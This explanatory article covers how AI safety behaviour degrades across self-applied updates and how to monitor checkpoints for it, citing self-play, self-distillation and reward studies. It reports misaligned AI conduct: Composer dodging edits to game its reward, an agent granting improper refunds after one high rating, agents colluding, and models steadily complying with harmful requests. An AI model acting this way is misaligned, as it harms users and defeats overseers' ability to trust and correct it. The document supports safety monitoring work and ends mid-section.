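# Detecting slow safety regression in language models that update themselves

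## What is slow safety regression in a model that updates itself?

Slow safety regression is a loss of safe behavior over many updates to an AI language model, none of which changes the model enough to be noticed alone. It is mainly a concern for models that update themselves by training on data, tasks or feedback they generate. Such a model might at first decline nearly every request for help with a weapon or a fraud, then decline far fewer after dozens of updates, even though each version behaved much like the one before it.

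A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides that training into two stages. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at predicting text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good results and teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data than pretraining. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests or accept correction. The same weights determine the model's skills and its safe habits, so training aimed at a skill can also change those habits.

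Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, as the model updates. Because a checkpoint stays fixed, anyone with access can test it, compare it with another or restore it.

### The self-update loop

In ordinary fine-tuning, people choose the training data. In a self-applied update the model supplies some or all of it, and the process runs as a loop:

1. The current model produces data: tasks, answers to tasks, or comments on answers.
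2. A filter or a reward selects what is worth learning from.
3. Training on the selected data changes the weights.
4. The changed model starts the next round.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) write one round of change as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ is the current system, τ is the record of its attempt at a task, r is the feedback on that attempt, and f is the rule that produces the changed system θ′. The task and the feedback can each come from outside or from the model, and the feedback may be only the model's criticism of its own work. Their θ covers the language model, its stored memory, its tools and its workflow. Only a change to the language model is a self-applied update, because changes to the other three don't alter its weights.

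In this account, the designer of such a loop looks for the f that yields the most total utility across all tasks. Utility usually means performance, so safe behavior counts only if someone includes it in the definition of utility. Shao and colleagues also point out that people have less control over the data than in ordinary fine-tuning, where they can read the examples beforehand and add some that teach safety.

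The loop takes several forms. In self-play, a model sets itself problems and learns from solving them. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks it can learn from and solving them. A program checks the answers by running the code, so the loop needs no examples written by people.

In self-distillation, one model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt with extra text, such as a hint or a comment on an earlier answer, and the student sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's word-by-word predictions toward the teacher's, until the model answers without the extra text roughly as it would have answered with it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies the recursive version, in which the updated student becomes the teacher for the next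 round. Each round is a step θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ), where L is the average gap between the two sets of predictions, ∇L is the direction in which that gap grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In some of the paper's runs, the extra text was the single word "Excellent". This version of the loop has no reward to pick out better replies, so only the extra text steers the model.

In the third form, the model writes its own fine-tuning data. Pope's GPT-4-era research agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs listed Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes the instructions and answers for its own fine-tuning. In SEAL, which MIT researchers published in 2025, the model is given a new text or task and writes training examples, and sometimes the settings for the training run. It then trains on the examples and is rewarded for writing ones that improve its performance after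 the update.

An update can be very small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the weights after each prompt and reply. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps. Testers evaluate checkpoints rather than individual steps, so how closely they can follow a change depends on how far apart the checkpoints are.

### Self-updating in practice

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run a loop of this kind on its coding model, Composer, while the model was in daily use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could ship a new version "as often as every five hours". Each cycle collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' exchanges with the current checkpoint, turned the users' reactions into rewards and computed new weights. The team then ran the new version through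 its test suites to check for significant regressions, and released it if the results were good. The loop was only partly closed, because Composer produced the replies but people supplied the feedback.

The gains were small. In a live comparison with users, edits by an improved Composer 1.5 stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These metrics track usefulness and don't measure how the model would respond to a harmful request.

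Jackson and colleagues also describe how Composer came to edit code less often. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Asking is often the right thing to do, so a single exchange might not look wrong to anyone. But the rate of editing fell steeply, and the team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Nobody had intended to train the model to avoid work. This example is not about safety, but a safety habit could weaken in the same way, and someone would have to be monitoring that habit to catch it.

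At the leading laboratories, the loop is longer and still includes people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes tracking how far AI is building the next version of itself. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. A screening system checked each of their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. This screening can stop a bad action, but it does not compare versions of a model.

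Versions are also improving faster. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

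In most of this work, Claude writes code and runs experiments while people choose the goals and judge the results, so it is not self-applied updating in the strict sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and says the company has not reached that point. The work still matters for detection because, as AI takes over more of the steps between one version and the next, people have fewer chances to notice that something has changed. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, alignment failures that start out rare could compound, becoming more common and harder to explain until people lose control.

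### Dispositions, drift and how testers measure them

A disposition is a stable tendency of a model, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Measuring one takes many questions, because a single reply can't establish a tendency. Drift is the difference in a measured disposition between a checkpoint and a reference model, the version the tester has chosen for comparison. Pope makes a related distinction between first-order values, which concern whether a model satisfies people's preferences within one interaction, and second-order values, which concern whether it continues to do so through further rounds of interaction and learning. Training has mostly aimed at first-order values, and a model can do well on those while drifting.

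The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. It depends on the requests as much as on the model. SORRY-Bench is a public test of 440 unsafe questions. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Qwen3 14B, a model with publicly available weights, complied with 31% of them before any self-training, a refusal rate of 69%. The same model refused or safely answered all 20 harmful prompts that the team had picked for training. Refusal rates for two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if both were measured on the same questions.

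Reading thousands of replies for every checkpoint would take people too long, so testers use a judge, a model that labels or grades another model's replies. SORRY-Bench includes a judge, built on the small model Mistral 7B, that labels each reply as refusal or compliance. In StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts, the judge gives each reply a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Qwen3 14B to give those scores, and it was also one of the two main models they tested.

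Some tests count safe replies rather than refusals, and the two can come apart. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent a memory of strategies from its past work and then sent it requests for risky code. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. That leaves a quarter of the requests ending in neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. (The agent's weights never changed in this experiment, so it is not a case of self-applied updating.)

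Many dispositions never show up as refusals. A value probe is a question or scenario that reveals such a disposition, such as seeking resources or resisting shutdown. A probe might put the model in charge of a company's servers, let it find a plan to replace it, and record what it does next. Tests of computer-using agents are similar. RiOSWorld, which Shao and colleagues used, includes risks such as phishing websites. Because the danger comes from the website rather than the user's request, the test measures whether the agent clicks.

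### Fifty small losses

Suppose that a model declines 97% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and that each self-applied update lowers the figure by half a percentage point. After 50 updates the refusal rate is

97 − (50 × 0.5) = 97 − 25 = 72%.

Out of every thousand harmful requests, the first version complies with 30 and the last, 50 updates later, complies with 280. Each update adds only five, or half a percentage point. On a test the length of SORRY-Bench, that is about two questions out of 440, which is hard to tell from chance. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one shows a drift of half a point every time, even though the last checkpoint has drifted 25 points from the original. At Composer's fastest pace, 50 updates would take 250 hours, a little over ten days.

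The losses need not be equal to add up. If each update instead removed 0.5% of the remaining refusals, the rate would end at about 75.5%, which is hardly better. But slow safety regression is a concern only to the extent that self-applied updates push in a consistent direction. If each update moved the rate half a point up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and after 50 updates the rate would typically be about three and a half points from where it began.

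A feedback loop in data filtering can supply that push. Pope imagines a model that is slightly biased against some group of people and removes implausible texts from its own training data. It keeps a few too many texts hostile to the group and drops a few too many favorable ones. The next model trains on the result, so it becomes more biased and filters the data even more unevenly. Pope compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it trains on new problems. In both cases, many individually reasonable updates add up to a problem in the model's overall behavior.

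Self-updating does not always make a model less safe, though. In early trials by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, recursive self-distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not make their models less safe, but some other choices of prompts and hints did. Shao and colleagues measured safety at every tenth step under Absolute Zero, and the scores trended downward.

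## Do self-updating models lose safety gradually?

Self-updating models lost safety gradually in most of the runs that researchers have followed step by step, though seldom at a constant rate. Shao and colleagues tracked two runs of Absolute Zero, one starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and the other from its coding counterpart (7B means about seven billion weights). At every tenth step of each 200-step run, they gave the model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, and HarmBench's own judge labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies, called the safe rate, fell as training went on.

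Shao and colleagues conclude that every step adds to the damage. Their plot has a smoothed curve through the scores, though, and smoothing would make a sudden drop look gradual. The plot is therefore better evidence of a decline over many steps than of a small loss at each one.

### Losses under self-play

The same paper gives exact figures for models before and after Absolute Zero training. The trained models are the finished versions that the method's developers released, not checkpoints from the 200-step runs. The tests are HarmBench, HEx-PHI (300 harmful requests), SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) and, for the coding models, RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code). The table gives refusal rates for RedCode-Gen and safe rates for the other tests, all in percent.

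| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety scores fall in all 14 comparisons, but by very different amounts. The 7B coder's seven-point fall on HarmBench amounts to 28 of the 400 requests. On RedCode-Gen, the same model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. Absolute Zero trains on coding tasks, so the loss may have been worst on the harmful requests that most resembled the training, though the paper doesn't test that explanation. Meanwhile, the 7B coder's accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, rose from 54.0%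 to 72.6%, so anyone tracking only the skill the loop was meant to improve would have seen improvement and missed the safety loss.

Shao and colleagues ran two further experiments on the 7B coder to look for the cause. They first read through the problems and solutions the model had generated, and found ordinary coding tasks with nothing harmful in them. They then fine-tuned the original model directly on all the correct solutions, without the self-play reward. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suggest that the pressure to optimize may be a main cause, but call the test preliminary. The comparison does show that much the same harmless data can do more or less damage depending on the training method, and that the loss isn't peculiar to self-play.

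Safety also declined in a different kind of self-training loop. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, sets itself increasingly hard tasks based on its recent failures. After self-training, the share of risky actions it carried out in the RiOSWorld test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the figure rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. It fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on reCAPTCHA tasks, which involve puzzles that websites use to block bots, but most other categories got worse. The team tested SEAgent only before and after self-training, so how its safety changed in between is unknown.

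*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) reports fuller curves. The researchers started with three small models that already had instruction and safety training: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, for 500 steps with EVOL-RL, which scores a group of the model's own answers to a reasoning problem against one another and reinforces the better ones. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

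Under EVOL-RL, refusal rates fell from 99.04% to 69.85% for Qwen, from 98.65% to 75.38% for Gemma and from 96.22% to 72.13% for Llama. About 15 to 20 percentage points of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

The decline was gradual but fastest at the start. Over the first 200 steps, the models' refusal rates fell by 7.5 to 10 points per 100 steps. The total fall was about 25 points, so the remaining 300 steps accounted for only 5 to 10, or two to three points per 100. Liu and colleagues describe the rates as stabilizing by the end, but a much longer run in the same paper suggests that the decline had only slowed. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 61.24% of the requests. If its refusal rate was also roughly 75% at step 500 in that run, it lost another 14 points at about 0.3 points per 100 steps. At that pace, tests run every 100 steps would look flat from one to the next, however long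 the testing continued.

These numbers warrant some caution. The paper proposes a training constraint to prevent the loss, and the unconstrained runs are the baseline it has to beat. It also reports the same end point, 69.85%, for Qwen and a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the 9B result is weak evidence on its own. The direction of the change is better supported, because Shao and colleagues independently found a loss under Absolute Zero with other models and other tests.

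The two teams measured losses of different sizes. The Qwen2.5 models lost between 4.5 and 7.8 points on HarmBench, while the instruction-tuned models lost around 25 on AdvBench. A model that refuses nearly everything can lose more points than one that gives a safe reply two times out of three. The tests, the number of steps and the definition of a good reply also differed, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences. A developer therefore can't use either figure to predict how fast its own loop will lose safety.

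### Losses under self-distillation

The largest changes come from the recursive self-distillation runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The team trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests, without writing any answers for the models to learn from. Both models answered all 20 requests safely before training. The teacher also saw a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", neither of which is an instruction to comply. Adding these cues to the untrained models' prompts either left compliance unchanged or lowered it.

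The team ran the loop in two versions. In the off-policy version, the model writes its answer after seeing the cue, then trains to make the same predictions without it. In the on-policy version, the model writes its answer without the cue, and the cue affects only the predictions that serve as the training target. Each pass through the set makes 20 updates, one per answer. The update counts below correspond to the passes reported in the paper, and the compliance figures come from SORRY-Bench.

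| Model | Version | Cue | Updates | Compliance | Average rise per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | off-policy | "Excellent" | 120 | 31% → 97% | 0.55 points |
| Phi-4 14B | off-policy | "Excellent" | 80 | 26% → 94% | 0.85 points |
| Phi-4 14B | off-policy | "I like Owls" | 60 | 26% → 89% | 1.05 points |
| Qwen3 14B | on-policy | "I like Owls" | 400 | 31% → 73% | 0.1 points |

Whether the change counts as slow depends on how often someone tests the model. A typical off-policy update moved compliance by a point or less, too little for most tests to detect. Over a full pass of 20 updates, the average change was 11 to 21 points, which almost any test would detect. In the on-policy run, a full pass moved compliance by only about two points.

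Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that compliance rose only when each round started from the model that the previous round had changed. It did not rise in a control experiment that froze the teacher at the original model, so that every round aimed at the same target. It fell slightly when they fine-tuned the models on the original 20 safe answers. The paper's tentative explanation is that the cue shifts the model's predictions a little, training makes the shift permanent, and the same cue then shifts the altered model a little further. The model writes new training answers in each round, and these become less safe as it becomes more compliant.

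This result is compatible with the finding that plain fine-tuning hurt the 7B coder more than self-play did, because the training data differed. The coder trained on solutions to programming problems, which contain no refusals, while the self-distillation control trained on refusals and other safe answers. Fine-tuning a model on its own output can make it more or less safe, depending on the output.

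Here too, the altered models did as well as before on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take this to mean that general capability tests may entirely miss a loss of safety.

In a more realistic version, a second model, Qwen3 8B, played a user giving feedback. It was told to be positive, accept refusals and never press for compliance, and at first it praised Qwen3 14B for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% in the off-policy version and 55% in the on-policy one. In the on-policy version, the simulated user had to respond positively to whatever it read, so once unsafe answers appeared, it praised them too. Real users are more varied, but a product that learns from user satisfaction has some of the same weakness.

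### Does a larger model lose more?

Under self-distillation, larger models generally became more compliant with unsafe requests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy "Excellent" runs on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The smallest model ended slightly less compliant than it began, and the change then grew with size, reaching a rise of 64 points on SORRY-Bench for the 32B model. This is partly because the small models complied more often to begin with and had less room to get worse. The researchers also propose that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompt, so the same cue affects them more in every round. The trend is hard to judge among the largest models because the 14B model had already risen by 66 points in the main experiment, and both it and the 32B model were close to the test's maximum score.

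In self-play, safety loss did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On HarmBench, the 14B base model lost more safety than the 7B one, but the 14B coder lost less than the 7B coder. Liu and colleagues saw similar curves for their 1B, 2B and 4B models. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the results are weak evidence of what a frontier model would do in the same loop.

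### How far the self-distillation result reaches

The figures of 94% and 97% describe a bad case because all 20 training requests in those runs were harmful, which would be rare in ordinary self-training. Random harmless prompts had no such effect in the team's early trials. Harmless prompts that the team chose as likely to cause the problem did raise compliance, to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4 in the off-policy version, but normal training sets aren't chosen that way.

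Mixtures of harmful and harmless requests are more worrying. With five harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones, off-policy training still brought Qwen3 to 72% and Phi-4 to 90%. On-policy training brought Phi-4 to 75%, but Qwen3 dropped to 14%, well below where it started. A model that updates itself on real conversations would receive some harmful requests, though they would probably make up less than a quarter of its data. Nobody knows yet how small the share can be before the effect disappears.

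The choice of checkpoint also affects the results. The team discarded any version that gave nonsensical replies more than 5% of the time, then picked from the rest the training pass with the highest combined misalignment score on the two safety tests, using a held-out set of questions. This is a reasonable way to measure how bad the misalignment can get, and using one pass for both tests avoids choosing the worst pass for each. But the headline numbers therefore come from the most misaligned coherent version, not from the end of a run of fixed length. A model that keeps training this way eventually breaks down, for instance by repeating the cue.

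### Evidence for sudden loss

Gradual training can cause what looks like a sudden loss of safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen in ordinary fine-tuning. It assumes that safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of possible weights, and that training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions, so safety hardly changes. But the training path curves and can carry the weights toward the sensitive directions increasingly fast.

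The result follows in two steps. Starting from almost no movement in the sensitive directions, the distance traveled along them grows with the square of training time, as it does for a car accelerating steadily from rest. The harm grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, then, the loss of safety is at least on the order of

λγ²t⁴,

where t is training time, γ measures how strongly the path bends toward the sensitive directions, and λ measures how steeply safety falls off along them. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If a model has lost 0.1 units of safety after 50 steps, it has lost 1.6 after 100 and 25.6 after 200. The curve is smooth throughout, but a monitor who tested at steps 50 and 200 would call it a collapse.

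Springer and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning experiments that fit this pattern, including models that stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how harmful the replies were only at the end of training, not over time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on 100 school math problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42. The same data raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, the Llama model scored 1.10, which shows no loss of safety. The researchers call the degradation inevitable when their conditions hold, so the Llama result suggests that those conditions don't always hold.

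The formula also doesn't fit the self-play curves well. It predicts a slow start and then acceleration, whereas the instruction-tuned models lost refusals fastest in the first 200 steps. Both could be true if the slow start lasts only a few steps, since the theorem covers just the beginning of training. The theorem also measures safety by the probability the model gives to ideal answers, which can shift for a while before a refusal turns into compliance. Finally, it assumes a fixed training goal, but in a self-update loop the goal changes along with the model.

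A clearer case of abrupt change comes from an agent whose weights stayed fixed. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a record of past cases and their ratings, and they gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, although "steady" is approximate because one changed answer in ten moves the score by ten points. Using the logs, they traced the collapse to an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60 and that had received a high rating. From then on, the agent treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

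### When rewards tip behavior

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Alignment Tipping Process* that an agent that learns from experience can cross a threshold after which immediate rewards govern its behavior instead of its earlier training. In their experiments, as in the refund case, the experience consists of past actions and rewards placed in the prompt.

One experiment gave agents math problems and a choice between using a coding tool, which cost 0.7 units, and reasoning unaided, which cost 0.2. Hard problems often required the tool, but easy ones rarely did. As the agents practiced on easy problems, they used the tool less on hard ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, which had been rewarded in training for using the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at the start and then on 41.4%, 32.5%, 26.8%, 22.3% and 17.2% over five rounds.

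That decline is steep, but it has no clear tipping point. The largest drop comes in the first round, and the drops then mostly get smaller. The paper places the sharpest drop for the Qwen models between the second and third rounds, but in its own table every Qwen model's largest drop comes earlier. Declining tool use is also more a loss of accuracy than of safety, although it shows rewards undoing a trained habit.

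The evidence for tipping is stronger in a game played by eight copies of Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude. Collusion paid off only if enough agents joined in; otherwise, the colluders lost money. With a threshold of four colluders, training against collusion had initially reduced it from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and to 35.7% with another. The agents then saw the others' choices and payoffs. Collusion rose from round to round when two or four colluders were enough, but when six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and it fell, often to near zero. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

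The same trained model could move toward the forbidden behavior or away from it, depending on whether its first attempts were rewarded. Such a reward could also change the model's weights, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. Han and colleagues didn't test that, though. A reward in a prompt takes effect at once, while the same reward in training would usually change the weights only a little at a time.

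### When stated values hold steady

Repeated self-modification doesn't always lead to drift, at least in what a model writes about itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of being happier and three with the goal of being better, for a total of 54 runs.

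Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the rewriting, even as the wording around them changed. Runs were usually limited to 20 versions, and many were far shorter. The two Claude models ended every run themselves, and Claude Opus 4.5 typically did so after one to three versions. Only one run, with GPT-4o, went through more than 100 versions, so the claim that these values persist over very long runs rests on a single case.

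The result is only weakly reassuring about self-applied updates. The weights stayed fixed, so each new prompt came from a model with the same underlying tendencies, and only text could accumulate. No outside reward pushed the prompts in another direction. Stroganov also notes that the analysis covers the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model could keep describing itself as honest in every version while its behavior changed, and a monitor that read only those descriptions would miss the change.

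### What each pattern means for a monitor

If safety declines evenly, the length of the test record matters much more than the exact spacing of the tests. Suppose a model loses seven points over 200 steps, as much as the 7B coder lost on HarmBench, and someone tests it every ten steps. Neighboring checkpoints would differ by about a third of a point, or one or two requests out of 400. The monitor has to keep all the scores and decide beforehand how large a total loss is acceptable, because no single drop between neighboring checkpoints is likely to prompt that decision.

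When safety declines mostly in the early steps, the first tests are the most valuable. A team that began monitoring the instruction-tuned models at step 200 would have missed a drop of 15 to 20 points. It would then have seen a further drop of 5 to 10 points over the next 300 steps and might have judged the loop fairly stable. Testing the model before the first self-applied update, and often in the early steps, takes little effort and would catch the early decline. The 5,000-step run is a reason to keep testing after the curve seems to level off.

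When safety declines at an accelerating rate, early tests can make the eventual loss look too small. Under the fourth-power formula, a model halfway through training has suffered only one sixteenth of its eventual loss, and a straight line drawn from the start through that point would predict only an eighth of the total. Good early results are therefore not a reason to test less often.

When safety drops suddenly, there is no earlier trend to extrapolate, so the interval between tests sets the longest time a changed model can run unnoticed. A record of what the model learned from in each interval helps most. Shao and colleagues could explain the collapse at round 60 because the logs contained the refund and its rating. In a loop driven by rewards, a high score for an action that breaks a rule is a warning, and it can appear before the behavior spreads.

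Under self-distillation, the model can also become steadily more compliant and then stop making sense. The dangerous versions are the intermediate ones, which are still fluent. A test of only the final model would show that it is broken but could miss that an earlier version had answered almost every harmful request. A monitor therefore needs to test the intermediate checkpoints and check separately that the replies are coherent, because a judge built to recognize refusals may mislabel gibberish.

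## What should be measured at each checkpoint?

At every checkpoint, the tester should measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless requests that look similar, and how it answers value probes, which test for dispositions that never show up as refusals. These measurements depend on choices the tester makes beforehand, so those choices must stay fixed for the results to be comparable across checkpoints. The tester should also keep every reply so that a better judge can later rescore the whole series.

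### How testers produce a refusal rate

Measuring a refusal rate requires a fixed set of requests. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that ten earlier test sets leaned toward certain harms, with fraud about three times as common as self-harm. Their own test has ten requests for each of 44 categories, or 440 in total. This balance helps a monitor notice when a model stops refusing only one kind of request, although a single changed answer moves a category's score by ten percentage points.

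A request can reveal a drop in refusals only if the reference model refuses it. Across the 56 models in the SORRY-Bench study, average compliance was 9 to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most models gave legal advice freely. If the reference model already answers all ten legal questions, those questions can't show any decline.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 requests. The self-play experiments used the 400 that are text only, and the other 110 are paired with images. A hundred of the text requests come with background material, such as a voter's profile and a request for a misleading email to that person, because a search engine would be little help with such a specific task. *HarmBench* sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids developers to tune on the test requests. A self-updating model needs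 the same separation, because if test requests leak into the data it writes for itself, the score may only show how well it has learned the test.

Sampling settings control how the model writes its replies. One of them, temperature, sets how much chance enters into each choice of word. SORRY-Bench uses a temperature of 0.7, while HarmBench has the model pick the most likely word every time. Removing chance makes results more repeatable, but it can hide an early shift toward harmful replies. If the probability of a harmful reply rises from 5% to 40%, the most likely reply may still be a refusal.

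Smaller details of the test setup also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum reply length could change measured attack success by up to 30%, at least when replies were scored by simple text matching, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma models complied 7 to 30 points more often when the tester left out the markers that normally frame a user's message.

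The wording of a request can matter more than any of these. SORRY-Bench rewrites its requests in 20 ways, including slang, other languages and persuasion. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests and 95% of those rewritten to misrepresent their purpose. A refusal rate therefore describes a model's response to one way of asking. Testing a few persuasive versions at each checkpoint might reveal weakening refusals before plain requests start to succeed, though nobody has tried this on a self-updating model.

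Finally, a judge labels the replies. In SORRY-Bench, a reply counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Everything else, including nonsense, counts as refusal. When Xie and colleagues wrote the requests in Morse code, most models failed to understand them and their compliance fell to nearly zero. A checkpoint that has started to write gibberish would look safer in the same way unless the tester also scores coherence.

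To choose a judge, the team labeled 7,040 replies by hand and measured how well each candidate agreed with those labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o scored 78.9. A Mistral 7B model scored 53.9 before training on some of the human labels and 81.0 afterward, and it took about 11 seconds per run, compared with more than four minutes for GPT-4o. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases scored 37.3. The Mistral judge is also better suited to tracking change over time because its weights are public, so a tester can keep using the same version, whereas a company can update a commercial judge partway through the series.

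### Harmless requests that look harmful

Each checkpoint should be tested on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests.

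Measuring refusals on both harmful and harmless questions helps a monitor interpret a drop. If refusals fall by five percentage points on the harmful questions and by 20 on the harmless ones, the model may mostly have become less overcautious. A fall only on the harmful questions is stronger evidence of a safety regression.

Röttger and colleagues labeled every reply by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. Two people read each reply and agreed at least 93.8% of the time. Hand labeling would be slow for a system that produces a new version every few hours, but the partial refusal label is worth keeping because a model that used to refuse could start giving a disclaimer and then answering.

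DriftCheck is much larger, with 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe one-line prompts. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) built it in *AlignGuard-LoRA* to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The safe prompts are mostly knowledge questions, such as what the official language of Suriname is. A model that began refusing every question containing the word "kill" would still answer nearly all of them. The safe prompts can therefore expose a model that refuses almost everything, but XSTest is better at finding one that has become overcautious. Some of the unsafe prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that developers use for safety training, so a model may already have been trained on them.

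### Eight releases and one set of prompts

Testers can track commercial models with a fixed set of prompts, even without knowing how the models were trained. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and then to their successors. People gave the replies 82,256 harmfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and separately flagged outright refusals.

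Harmful replies became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, and less common from Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large. The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The paper reports an overall rise of 8% for the GPT models, but its rates for each generation go from about 5% of prompts to about 27%. It also reports a modest improvement for the Qwen models, though their rates hardly differ between generations. The group of raters also changed, from 17 people to 12, and if the second group was stricter, that could explain some of the apparent drift.

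The separate count of refusals is the most useful part of the design. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than their predecessors, and they attribute the Claude models' low harm scores largely to refusal. A successor that refuses less can give more harmful answers, more safe and helpful ones, or both. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these outcomes, so a monitor should also record how harmful the answers are. (These were ordinary product releases with many changes between them, not self-applied updates.)

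### Value probes

Even a very good refusal test covers only requests that a model should refuse, so it can't show whether the model has started to hold on to access it no longer needs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a set of value probes for such changes and a trial of them on two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

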